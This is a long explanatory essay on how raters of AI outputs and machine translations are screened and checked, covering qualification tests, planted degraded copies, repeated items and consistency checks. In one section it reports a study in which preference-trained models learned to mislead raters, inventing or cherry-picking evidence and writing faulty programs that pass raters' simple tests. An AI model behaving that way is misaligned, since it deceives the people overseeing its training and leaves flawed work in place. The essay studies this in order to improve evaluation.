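Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, published the counts that the large developers left out. They searched Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, for people who could evaluate summaries. Every candidate was in the United States, had completed more than 1,000 tasks and had an approval rate of at least 99%.

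The qualification task started with training on six qualities, including grammar, faithfulness to the article and coverage of its main points. Applicants summarized the instructions in their own words. Then they read three documents, each with one summary, and answered yes or no for each quality. The researchers' ratings were the answer key. The last document included an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers. Applicants who passed the check advanced as "gold" raters if they made no mistakes and as "silver" raters if they made one.

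In the endurance task, raters scored 40 summaries in ten batches, which took about an hour, and everyone who finished passed. They scored each summary from 1 to 10 on the most subjective of the six qualities, how well it captured the most important information.

| Stage | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Started the qualification task | 200 |
| Passed the attention check | 138 |
| Qualified as gold or silver | 26 |
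| Accepted the endurance task | 19 |
| Finished the endurance task | 12 |
| Finished a final rating task within a week | 8 |

Nearly a third of the applicants failed the attention check despite excellent approval rates on the platform, so those rates were a poor predictor of careful work. The process cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 raters.

The endurance task tested stamina, but at least one rater who passed seems not to have done the work. This rater submitted most batches in less time than people usually need to read the article. Krippendorff's alpha among the 12 finishers was 0.396, and it rose to 0.454 without this rater. A minimum reading time would have been easy to add. The task's length was still useful, because Zhang and colleagues found that they could not distinguish a rater's agreement with others from chance until the rater had completed at least eight batches.

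For the final task, raters compared summaries with a reference summary and scored how much information they shared. Alpha was 0.534 among the eight selected raters who finished, and 0.080 among 276 people who had not taken the tests. Vetted raters from a commercial service reached 0.513. The researchers also tried letting anyone take part and discarding weak raters afterwards with a statistical filter. At its most lenient setting, the filter kept 19% of the untested people and raised alpha to 0.380, but each usable rater cost $175, compared with $27 through the pipeline.

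The pipeline was good at finding raters who agreed with each other, but *A Needle in a Haystack* leaves open whether they were right. On 50 sampled questions, the correlation between their scores and those of experts was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65, which includes both strong agreement and strong disagreement. The experts were also an imperfect standard, with an alpha of 0.52 among themselves. On the endurance task, three researchers who served as experts reached a kappa of only 0.268, while the best-matched pair of selected raters reached 0.55. Perhaps the selected raters had settled on a simpler rule for what makes a summary good.

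### Whether a pass carries over to the real comparisons

Suppose a rater gets 90% of obvious pairs right and 60% of subtle ones. On a test in which 80% of the pairs are obvious, the rater's expected score is 84%. If 80% of the real pairs are subtle, the same rater will get only 66% of them right.

In OpenAI's summarization data, researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing a model's summary with one written by a person, but only about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same trained model. If they took a 20-pair test with a pass mark of 15, scored against a colleague's choices, they would pass about 80% of the time with the easier pairs and about 25% of the time with the harder ones.

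Organizers sometimes choose easy items on purpose. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested raters with four questions on which earlier raters had strongly agreed. Such questions are a sensible way to check that raters understand the instructions, but they don't measure how raters will handle borderline cases.

The gaps also change as models improve. In an early example, *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), untrained people judged whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a model. They were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with its successor GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. Their confidence hardly changed. When they explained their answers, they mentioned spelling, grammar and style about twice as often as content, although GPT-3 already wrote fluently. Short training raised accuracy to 55% at best. The experiment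 shows how a cue can stop working from one model to the next, although it tested whether people could recognize a machine's writing, not whether they could judge its quality.

Preference training can make the problem worse, because it rewards answers that raters approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this with small models that are now well out of date. They recruited 35 people to judge answers about long texts and 10 students to judge computer programs. All of them practiced on warm-up examples, and the researchers checked their skills by their error rates. The raters then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which:

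| Task | Error rate before training | Error rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models had barely become more accurate, but their mistakes had become harder to spot. On the reading task, they learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for wrong answers. On the programming task, raters usually checked a program by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. Wen and colleagues imitated this by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests available, and it learned to write faulty programs that passed the raters' tests. A rater who qualified on the original model's programs would have shown they could catch mistakes that the trained model made less often. The raters had only three minutes per reading question and ten per program, and might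 have judged more accurately with more time.

Experience with AI writing tools can make raters much better at telling AI text from human text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked people to separate human articles from AI articles on the same topics. Four participants who didn't use AI for writing flagged 56.7% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones. Five who often used it for writing flagged 92.7% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones. The pooled d′, calculated with the formula for yes-or-no reports, was about 0.1 for the first group and more than 3 for the second. Yet their average confidence was 4.03 and 4.39 out of 5, respectively, which is a reason to be wary of selecting raters by asking them how well they can judge.

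The experienced group then judged articles from other models, including some that the researchers had paraphrased or "humanized" to avoid detection. These are the shares of AI articles that each person caught:

| Rater | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% |
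| 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% |
| 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |

For four of the five raters, the original result carried over well. Rater 3 would have passed any reasonable test based on the first three columns, but then failed completely after relying too heavily on informality as a sign of a human writer. The majority vote still caught 29 of the 30 o1-pro articles that had not been humanized, which hid Rater 3's failure. A developer might not notice such a failure in preference training, where a single rater often judges each pair.

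How closely the test resembles the job also matters. In *Improving Data Quality via Pre-Task Participant Screening in Crowdsourced GUI Experiments*, Miyama, Nakamura and Yamanaka (2026) had 519 people resize a picture of a bank card on their phones to match a real one, then tap targets on the screen. Filtering out people who resized the picture inaccurately made the data on missed taps much more regular but had less effect on the speed data. The researchers also warn that some people may be careful in a short test and careless afterwards.

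### Experts and lay raters in 2026

If ordinary raters can't see the differences between current models' answers, the obvious remedy is to hire experts. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared the two groups on emotional support from AI, using three factors called Soothe, Reframe and Endorse:

| Agreement | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
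| Between two lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Between the lay average and the expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The figures for lay pairs come from a different statistic, so the comparison is only approximate, but the difference is large. Averaging lay raters' scores helps considerably because it cancels out much of their individual noise. On Endorse, the lay average matched the experts' average about as well as one expert matched another.

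Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement, however. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts scored conversations for skill at conflict resolution and project management. After several rounds of calibration, their kappa was still between 0.45 and 0.64. Agreement was even lower in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), where 16 experts had an average pairwise correlation of 0.158. These experts scored nearly all the answers close to the maximum, so the low correlation is poor evidence that they missed real differences. Items like these would be useless for deciding which experts to hire.

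All these figures measure agreement. Yang and colleagues came closer to measuring accuracy in their study of attorneys. The attorneys put two documents in the intended order about two-thirds of the time, so a test with a 75% pass mark would reject many of them.

Lay raters can still notice some differences in the work of recent models. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had crowdsourced raters compare human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Three raters judged each sample, scoring informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness separately. They rated the human summaries higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but found those of GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent. Four automated methods that checked claims against outside sources also scored the human summaries as more factual, so the raters seem to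 have noticed a real difference, at least on average, rather than simply rewarding fluent writing. Liu and colleagues argue that asking only for an overall preference can hide such differences, because raters may confuse fluency with content. In their study, though, raters also ranked the human summaries higher overall.

### Drawing test items from the current model

The best source of test items is the work that raters are about to do. Developers can take prompts from the same pool as the real ones, have the current model answer them with the same settings, and pair the answers in the same way. A fixed set of items stops resembling the real work as training changes the model. In OpenAI's 2019 project, the benchmark items looked just like the real ones at first but became distinguishable as training went on.

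The answer key must be more reliable than the judgments it will test. For programs, it can come from a large set of automated tests. Wen and colleagues' programming problems had 34 tests each on average, many more than their raters wrote. For reading questions, the key came from three to five people working without a time limit. When no objective check exists, several experts can judge each pair separately and then discuss their disagreements.

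A pair on which the experts first disagreed should stay in the test if their discussion turns up a decisive reason, such as an error that one expert had missed. Dropping every such pair would remove many of the subtle ones that the test most needs. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) kept only pairs that two raters both considered correct and unambiguous. That makes sense for a benchmark of AI judges, which needs dependable labels, but it would make a screening test for human raters too easy. Pairs that remain in dispute can't show who discriminates well, but developers should record how many there are, because the same share of the real work may have no clear answer.

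Developers should also check which cues their raters depend on. Suppose a test has 40 pairs of answers and a pass mark of 27. The more confident answer is better in 20 pairs and worse in the other 20. A rater who gets 19 of the first set and 8 of the second right passes with exactly 27. But this rater mostly follows confidence, and will do badly if training makes the model's wrong answers sound more certain. Developers can catch this by setting a separate pass mark for each set.

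A random sample of current pairs estimates how accurately a rater will label typical pairs, but it may contain few of the persuasive mistakes that preference training encourages. Developers can look for these mistakes among pairs where the reward model gives a higher score to the answer marked worse in the answer key. They should score raters on these pairs separately, because adding them to the random sample would understate raters' accuracy on typical work.

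The test needs new items after every substantial change to the model, and both applicants and existing raters need to take it. Keeping some old items makes a drop in scores easier to interpret. If scores fall only on the new items, the comparisons have probably become harder, whereas a drop on both old and new items suggests that the raters have changed.

A collapse like that of Russell's third rater is obvious from 30 articles, but smaller declines are much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one rater's accuracy has fallen from 75% to 65%, a developer would need about 330 pairs from before the change and another 330 from after it. Pooling results from many raters reveals a general decline much sooner, but it doesn't show which raters can no longer do the job.

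## Degraded copies and repeated items hidden in the work

Someone who passes a qualification test may have paid a friend to take it, or may stop trying once the real work begins. For these reasons, when Graham, Baldwin and colleagues hired people on Mechanical Turk to judge machine translations in *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*, they hid checks throughout the work instead of using a qualification test. The checks didn't need an answer key made of opinions, because organizers who damage a translation themselves know that the damaged copy is worse, just as a sensory scientist knows which drink has more sugar.

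### What a batch of 100 contained

The translations came from systems that competed in 2012 at WMT, an annual evaluation of machine translation. Raters scored either adequacy or fluency. For adequacy, they saw a human reference translation above the machine's version and moved a slider to show how much they agreed that the two had the same meaning. For fluency, they saw only the machine's version. The slider had 100 positions but no numbers. Raters saw one machine translation at a time and couldn't go back to change a score.

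| Items in each batch | Number | Counterpart in the same batch |
|---|---|---|
| System outputs | 70 | 30 have one, 40 have none |
| Human reference translations | 10 | System outputs of the same sentences |
| Degraded copies | 10 | The undamaged outputs |
| Exact repeats | 10 | The same outputs, shown earlier or later |

At least 40 other items separated the two members of a pair, so raters were unlikely to remember the score they had given before.

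To make a degraded copy for the adequacy task, a program deleted a run of words from a random place in the translation. Early trials showed that the cut had to grow with the sentence:

| Words in the translation | Words deleted |
|---|---|
| 2–3 | 1 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–8 | 3 |
| 9–15 | 4 |
| 16–20 | 5 |
| More than 20 | A fifth, rounded down |

For example, "The minister said on Tuesday that the new bridge would open in March" has 13 words and would lose four, perhaps the last four. For the fluency task, the program repeated two words elsewhere in the sentence. Two were enough for a sentence of any length.

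The human references mainly helped to catch raters who cheated. In the adequacy task, a reference was identical to the text displayed above it, so anyone who read both should have scored it near the top, but many raters didn't.

### Comparing raters with themselves

A drop of five points on a degraded copy means a lot if the rater's scores for repeated items differ by one point, but little if they differ by 20. Graham and colleagues therefore used the repeats to measure each rater's noise. They then tested the null hypothesis that the rater's score gaps were no larger on degraded pairs than on repeated pairs.

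They used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. The analyst ranks all of a rater's gaps from smallest to largest and adds up the ranks of the degraded pairs. One batch has ten pairs of each kind, so the total should be about 105 if the rater treats them alike, and it can be at most 155. The rater passes at the 5% level with a total of at least 128. Raters who complete several batches have more pairs, which makes the test more sensitive.

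This leaves raters free to use the slider in their own way. Suppose one rater scores an item s and another scores it a·s + b, where b reflects the second rater's severity and a (a positive number) reflects how widely that rater spreads the scores. The second rater's gap between two items is then a·(s₁ − s₂). The severity cancels out, and the spread multiplies every gap by the same amount, so the order of the gaps stays the same.

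Raters use this freedom heavily. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) compares the scores that groups of raters gave to identical sets of translations in the 2022 WMT evaluation. One rater never gave a score below 52, and another scored every translation from 83 to 87. Comparing their raw scores with an expert's could count against both raters, even if they ranked the translations perfectly.

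In *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013) tried an earlier version of the method on fluency and gave a further argument against relying on experts. If organizers select raters for agreement, agreement among the remaining raters will rise whether or not their judgments are any better.

Raters who follow the wrong cue can still pass the test. Cleo and Dev, who score by length, would pass the adequacy test because deleting words makes the copy shorter, but they would fail the fluency test, where the copy is longer than the original. WMT's own degraded copies later removed the difference in length. Knowles and Lo describe how, by 2018, its organizers were replacing a run of words with an equally long run from another translation.

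### How many raters passed

| Task | Raters | Passed the degraded-copy test | Also passed the repeat check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish to English, fluency | 102 | 54 (53%) | 53 |
| Spanish to English, adequacy | 319 | 94 (29%) | 94 |
| English to Spanish, fluency | 37 | 22 (59%) | 21 |
| English to Spanish, adequacy | 45 | 21 (47%) | 21 |

The repeat check in the last column tested whether a rater's scores for repeated items differed significantly between the first and second showing. It removed only two more people. Someone who clicks at random or never moves the slider gives about the same average both times, so this check is unlikely to catch them. The repeats were more useful as a measure of noise.

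Many of the raters who failed were probably doing their best. Graham and colleagues refused payment only when a rater's answers were clearly automatic or extremely careless. In the Spanish-to-English adequacy task, they paid for 76% of the batches but used only 35%.

The pass rate also depends heavily on the statistical test. In the 2013 version, 13.1% of raters passed under a t-test comparing average gaps, and 35.7% passed under a rank-based test of the same scores.

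With equal numbers of judgments, 70% of the pairs of Spanish-to-English translation systems differed significantly on the filtered scores, compared with 20% under the original WMT method, in which raters ranked five translations at a time. However, Graham and colleagues had also changed the question, the scale and the raters, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the filter.

### The useful raters it discards

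In *Towards Efficient Machine Translation Evaluation by Modelling Annotators* (2018), Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn argued that the filter, which Baldwin had helped design, was too strict. Using data from WMT's 2016 evaluation, they correlated each rater's scores with the average scores of raters who had passed the test. About a third of the raters with a correlation above 0.6 had failed it. Few inaccurate raters passed overall, but the test worked badly for Turkish-to-English translation, where 68% of the 256 raters failed and their accuracy overlapped heavily with that of the raters who passed.

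"Accuracy" here means agreement with the approved raters. This measure should, if anything, favor those raters, so it is unlikely to explain the overlap.

Mathur and colleagues blame the small number of planted items. A simpler test, which only counts how often a rater scores the degraded copy below the original, shows the problem. With ten pairs, a rater needs at least 9 correct to rule out guessing at the 5% level, and someone who is right 80% of the time reaches that only 38% of the time. With 30 pairs, the threshold is 20, and the same person reaches it 97% of the time. The real test also uses the size of each gap, so it should do somewhat better, but it is also weak when there are few pairs.

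The original pass rates fit this explanation. In the English-to-Spanish adequacy task, raters who passed had completed about ten batches each, while those who failed had completed about three. Better raters may stay longer, but completing more batches also gives the test more pairs.

Organizers could plant more items, but checks already took up 30 of every 100 judgments. Mathur and colleagues prefer to keep everybody and give more weight to the precise raters. In their model, rater j's score for translation i is:

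r_ij = μ_i + β_j + noise, with variance 1/τ_j

Here μ_i is the translation's true quality, β_j is the rater's leniency, and τ_j is the rater's precision. The planted items enter as constraints: a degraded copy must have a lower μ than its original, and the two showings of a repeated item must have about the same μ. A program estimates all the quantities together. If it already knew each rater's leniency and precision, its estimate of quality would be:

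μ_i = Σ τ_j (r_ij − β_j) / (1 + Σ τ_j)

The 1 comes from the model's starting assumption that true qualities follow a standard normal distribution. A rater whose noise has half the standard deviation of another rater's gets four times the weight.

With five raters per translation, the model's estimates correlated 0.72 with the benchmark, compared with 0.65 for a plain average of standardized scores. The model failed on one rater who gave 0 to everything in one batch and mostly 100 to the rest, so a quick check for absurd scoring patterns is still worth doing, even if no other raters are removed. Preference training can also use weights of this kind.

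### What WMT does now

By 2024, WMT was using professional translators for the language pairs it managed directly. They marked each error as minor or major, then scored the translation from 0 to 100. According to Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 12 of the 100 text segments in each task were degraded copies. A program replaced part of the text with random words in the same language, making as many replacements as there were sentences. In one example, "the meeting again yesterday" became "the meeting squirrels are never". If a rater's scores for the copies weren't significantly lower than for the originals, the organizers gave the whole task to someone else.

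In the final data, 96% of the copies scored below their originals. That figure excludes failed tasks, so it overstates how reliably raters noticed the damage. Experiments with the same kind of annotation found lower rates. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), raters scored the original above the copy in 86% of cases but marked the planted error in only 56%. Some may have noticed the error and lowered the score without marking anything. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), the pass rate was about 65% for ordinary annotation and 69% when an AI system marked errors in advance, although the planted errors were deliberately left unmarked.

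Degraded copies can also affect the scores of items that follow them. Knowles and Lo found that raters scored unchanged sentences slightly lower after seeing damaged ones earlier in the same document. Graham and colleagues didn't have this problem because their raters judged sentences in isolation, but most evaluations now present whole documents.

In 2025, WMT's organizers dropped the degraded copies because of their cost and low reliability. Instead, every rater completed the same control task, and two raters scored each segment of the main work. A control task lets organizers estimate how severe each rater is and how closely they agree with others. The average correlation between raters ranged from 0.17 for translations into Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. But because no item was known to be worse than another, even the 0.96 could come from raters who share a bias.

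For 2026, WMT (2026) planned another large change, a contrastive evaluation in which raters see several translations of the same document side by side. Graham and colleagues had shown one translation at a time precisely to stop neighboring translations from influencing the score. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, argue that the comparison is useful, because an error in one translation helps raters to find errors in the others. They tested the format on professional translators and hid two repeats among the 12 translations of each document:

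| Translations per screen | Seconds per segment | Average gap between one rater's two scores | Average gap between two raters' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 9.7 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 14.1 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 10.5 | 17.0 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 8.4 | 19.0 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations per screen, which was the fastest format and produced the best agreement between raters. Individual raters were no more self-consistent with this format than when they saw one translation at a time. Raters could return to earlier screens, so anyone who recognized a repeated item could make the two scores match.

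The repeats measure whether raters score consistently, but without degraded copies they don't test whether raters can tell better items from worse ones. WMT's plan left the exact protocol open, but WMT's annotation software supports planted checks. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes a dashboard where organizers can track how often raters pass them.

### Removing raters who disagree with the group

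Researchers who test video quality often screen viewers without planting degraded copies or repeated items. They compare each viewer's scores with everyone else's and drop viewers who don't fit. *Subject Screening* (Pinson, 2015) describes several rules for doing this. One, from the International Telecommunication Union's recommendation BT.500, discards viewers whose ratings frequently disagree with those of others. It may discard someone who ranks the videos in the same order as the group but scores them all higher or lower. Two test plans from the Video Quality Experts Group (VQEG) avoid this problem by using correlations. All the automated rules depend on thresholds that Pinson calls "essentially educated guesses".

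Correlation rules can still remove an accurate minority. Pinson suggests that if organizers lowered the threshold in one of the VQEG plans to about 0.30, it would probably remove only people who had misunderstood the task. But among the four invented raters, this threshold would remove only Ana, the one accurate rater, whose correlation with the group's average is 0.29, compared with 0.62 for Ben and 0.80 for Cleo and Dev.

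A degraded-copy test would give the opposite result. If organizers added a factual error to some answers without changing their length, Ana would score the altered copies lower than the originals. Cleo and Dev would score both the same, and Ben would do no better than chance.

Pinson reports that many psychologists object to dropping any viewer unless the person clearly misunderstood the task or found it too difficult. For example, a viewer might rate how much they liked the film instead of the picture quality, or use the scale backwards. If nobody can explain why a viewer scored differently, these psychologists assume the difference is real and belongs in the analysis. This approach keeps people like Ana, but also people like Ben, whose scores look normal.

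As a compromise, Pinson recommends analyzing the data with and without the exclusions, noting any conflicting conclusions, and stating exactly why each person was dropped. In the invented example, answer 6 contains five factual errors, more than any other. With all four raters, its average score is 6.0, and it ties for second place with two better answers. Without Ana, it averages 7.7 and takes second place alone. A reader who saw both results would know that the ranking depends on Ana, and could ask whether she was careless or had noticed something the others missed.

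The same practice would suit preference training. Developers could fit the reward model with and without the excluded raters, then examine the answers whose scores change most. They couldn't determine from the comparison which version is right.

### What attention checks miss

Attention checks test whether raters are reading carefully, not whether they can tell items apart. Some degraded copies are hardly more demanding, because a rater needs little skill in judging translations to object to an out-of-place mention of squirrels.

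Comparing real outputs can be much harder than spotting a degraded copy. Under the formula for two-way choices, a rater will pick an original over its degraded copy 98% of the time if the two are at a distance (d′) of 3. If the outputs of two strong systems are at a distance of 0.3, the same rater will pick the better one only 58% of the time, however carefully they read. Researchers showed in 2025 that AI tools can pass attention checks, so a pass no longer proves that a person was paying attention.

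Failing a check is more informative than passing one, because a rater who can't see an obvious error is unlikely to see a subtle one. Organizers should still allow for an occasional mistake, especially if they have planted only a few checks.

To test whether raters can tell items apart during the work, organizers need to plant errors that resemble the ones they want raters to catch. In preference training, they could take a correct answer to a medical question, change one dose, and ask raters to choose between the two versions, which would match in length, tone and layout. If the planted errors varied in size, from a dose ten times too high to one slightly too high, organizers could estimate each rater's just noticeable difference without a separate test.

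Anyone planting degraded answers would first have to confirm that each one is worse than the original. Deleting a fifth of a wordy chatbot answer may improve it, although the same cut almost always harms a translation. They would also need to vary the errors, because if every planted error were a wrong dose, raters could learn to check the doses and skim the rest.

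## Checking judgments that have no correct answer

Organizers can test raters of medical answers by planting an error, such as a wrong dose, that makes an answer worse for everybody. They can't do this when raters judge whether a joke is funny, a tone is too cold or a request is harmful, because people may reasonably disagree. They can still test whether each rater's answers are consistent with each other. If someone scores the same joke 10 on Monday and 90 on Thursday, it is hard to know which score a model should learn from.

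### Four consistency checks

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe four such checks, which they adapt from research on surveys and decision-making:

| Check | What the organizers do | What inconsistent answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Show the same item on another occasion | The rater has no opinion about it |
| Wording | Ask for the same thing in other words | The rater reacts to the phrasing |
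| Order | Swap the positions of two answers | The rater takes a shortcut, such as favoring whatever comes first |
| Related items | Show different items that involve the same value | The rater has no settled position on that value |

The checks on time, wording and order measure the share of items that the rater answers the same way twice. On a 100-point scale, two scores can count as the same if they are within about 15 points of each other. The check on related items measures the correlation between their scores.

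Ghafouri and colleagues call an answer a non-attitude if the rater has no opinion and responds only to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. The term comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. A constructed preference is an opinion the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out, as when people react differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality". The organizers can learn something about what the rater cares about from a constructed preference, but nothing from a non-attitude.

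Inconsistent answers don't prove that a rater has no preference. Suppose that a rater picks answer A over answer B with probability p each time, independently of earlier choices. The chance of making the same choice twice is:

P(same choice) = p² + (1 − p)²

A rater who chooses A 75% of the time repeats the choice only 62.5% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In the small experiment described earlier, ten people made the same choice again after three days in 68% of comparisons. By this formula, that is the rate expected from raters who choose their favorite 80% of the time.

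### Consistent answers to a different question

Suppose a user writes that they have just lost their job. One answer lists the benefits they can claim, and the other offers sympathy. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean practical will pick the list today and next week, in either position and however the user phrases the message, and will favor practical answers in similar conversations. Another rater, who takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive, will choose sympathy just as consistently. Both raters pass all four checks, and the organizers may conclude that the raters have different values when they have only understood the question differently.

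Wang, Díaz and colleagues, in *Just a Strange Pic*, found signs that raters understood "harm" differently in 5,372 comments on AI-generated images. The task offered raters categories such as bias, violence and sexual content, but some also explained their harm scores by pointing to distorted faces, poor image quality or a mismatch between the picture and the prompt. The comments were optional and a third of the 637 raters wrote none, so we can't tell from them how common each understanding was.

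Coyne blames vague instructions for part of the problem. OpenAI told raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but raters could have judged this by company policy, their own standards or those of their community.

Organizers can reduce the ambiguity by asking about practicality and warmth separately, with examples of each. They can also interview raters, or look for items that groups score differently even after the analyst accounts for overall severity, a method called differential item functioning. If two groups differ by 5 points on most answers but by 40 on answers that offer only sympathy, they may understand the question differently or just value sympathy differently, so interviews are still useful.

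### How often scores changed in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people chat with 21 language models and rate the answers with a slider that recorded scores from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate, from 0 to 100, how harmful 150 requests to an AI were.

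Few of the items were designed as repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues used a program that measures how similar two texts are in meaning. They set the minimum similarity at 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where 1 is the maximum, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the same rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points:

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
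| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Many of the inconsistencies in these counts may be reasonable. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts and answers. In most of the others, the prompt was the same but the answer was different, and a rater may have had a good reason to prefer one answer. The overall rate is also uncertain. An appendix on other similarity thresholds gives a rate of 54.9% for PRISM at the same threshold of 0.9, based on 43,933 pairs instead of 683, with no explanation for the discrepancy.

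The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of the seven made the same request in different words, and that in the other four, one prompt was more harmful. A rater who sees that difference should score the two prompts differently. Under the definitions in the appendix, which fit the published totals, raters scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases. These cases make up 44% of the 240 "inconsistencies" in the headline figure, although the later analysis treats them as correct.

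### The greeting rated 10, 50 and 100

To study consistency over time, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 in which the same person had given different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. They classified each case by judgment, considering the type of content, the quality of the answer and whether anybody could plausibly hold a stable preference about it:

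| Classification | Cases | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 |
| Measurement artifact, such as misreading the task | 4 (9%) | 31.0 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 |

In one case, a user typed "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the same rater scored this reply 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, since it is hard to imagine a preference that would produce all three scores. In another case, a rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They classify this as a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

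All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes. The classifiers had already decided that nobody could have a stable preference about such exchanges, which makes this result less informative. The 44 cases also can't show how common inconsistency is, because the selection left out every repeat whose scores were within 15 points.

Raters may have scored some of these "repeats" at the same time. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, they scored two answers from the same model together, and a model could easily give the same answer twice to a simple message. Several of the published examples, such as thanks for some investment advice, make sense only in the middle of a particular conversation, so the rater probably saw both copies on one screen. Four of the nine published examples also include a score of exactly 50, which might come from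 a slider left in the middle. Different scores for identical texts would still be a poor training signal, but they wouldn't show that the rater's opinion had changed. Scoring two copies together can't fully explain the greeting, because three ratings of one model's answer require at least two turns.

### The same request in different words

For the three PluriHarms pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request worded in different technical terms. Differences of more than 30 points occurred in 24% of cases for the reactor pair, 22% for a pair about finding flaws in software, and only 5% for a harmless pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives.

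This is sensitivity to wording only if the prompts really are equivalent, and one researcher decided that they were. The two reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so raters as a group found one of them more alarming. That prompt involved ignoring alarms, while the other involved maximizing power output. People who know little about reactors might not realize that both describe the same danger, which would be a gap in their knowledge rather than a lack of preference.

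Changing the format of a question can also change the answer. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students score AI answers separately and, at a different time, choose between two answers. With "no preference" as a third option, the choice implied by a student's scores matched the same student's direct choice 60% of the time. This was hardly more often than two different students using the same format agreed with each other (54% to 59%). Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats may measure partly different things, in which case neither answer has to be wrong.

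### Whether filtering improves the labels

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent raters judge harm differently. For PluriHarms, they measured inconsistency as before, dividing the variance of a rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by that rater's random baseline. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and inconsistency correlated with average harm score at −0.65.

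However, this measure can penalize raters who discriminate well. Suppose a rater scores five requests about weapons, ranging from a history question to a request for attack instructions, and five about privacy with a similar range. If the rater gives each set 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, the scores vary as much within each theme as overall. The ratio is about 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. A rater who gives every weapons request 90 and every privacy request 40 gets a ratio of 0 and looks perfectly consistent.

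The example is close to how Li and colleagues built their dataset. They had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, from completely benign to clearly harmful, and selected prompts across that range. A rater who judges every request on an alarming theme to be harmful would tend to have both low "inconsistency" and high harm scores, which might explain part of the 13-point gap. Organizers could test this by checking how closely each rater's scores follow the intended levels of harm. Across prompts, the average human scores correlated 0.59 with those levels.

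Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of five raters and labeled each prompt harmful or harmless by majority, with a cutoff of 50 points. Compared with groups drawn from all raters, the label flipped on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they used only the more consistent half, and on 11 when they used only the less consistent half. The most quoted result, that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority label on 18.6% of prompts, seems to add the two counts together (28 of 150).

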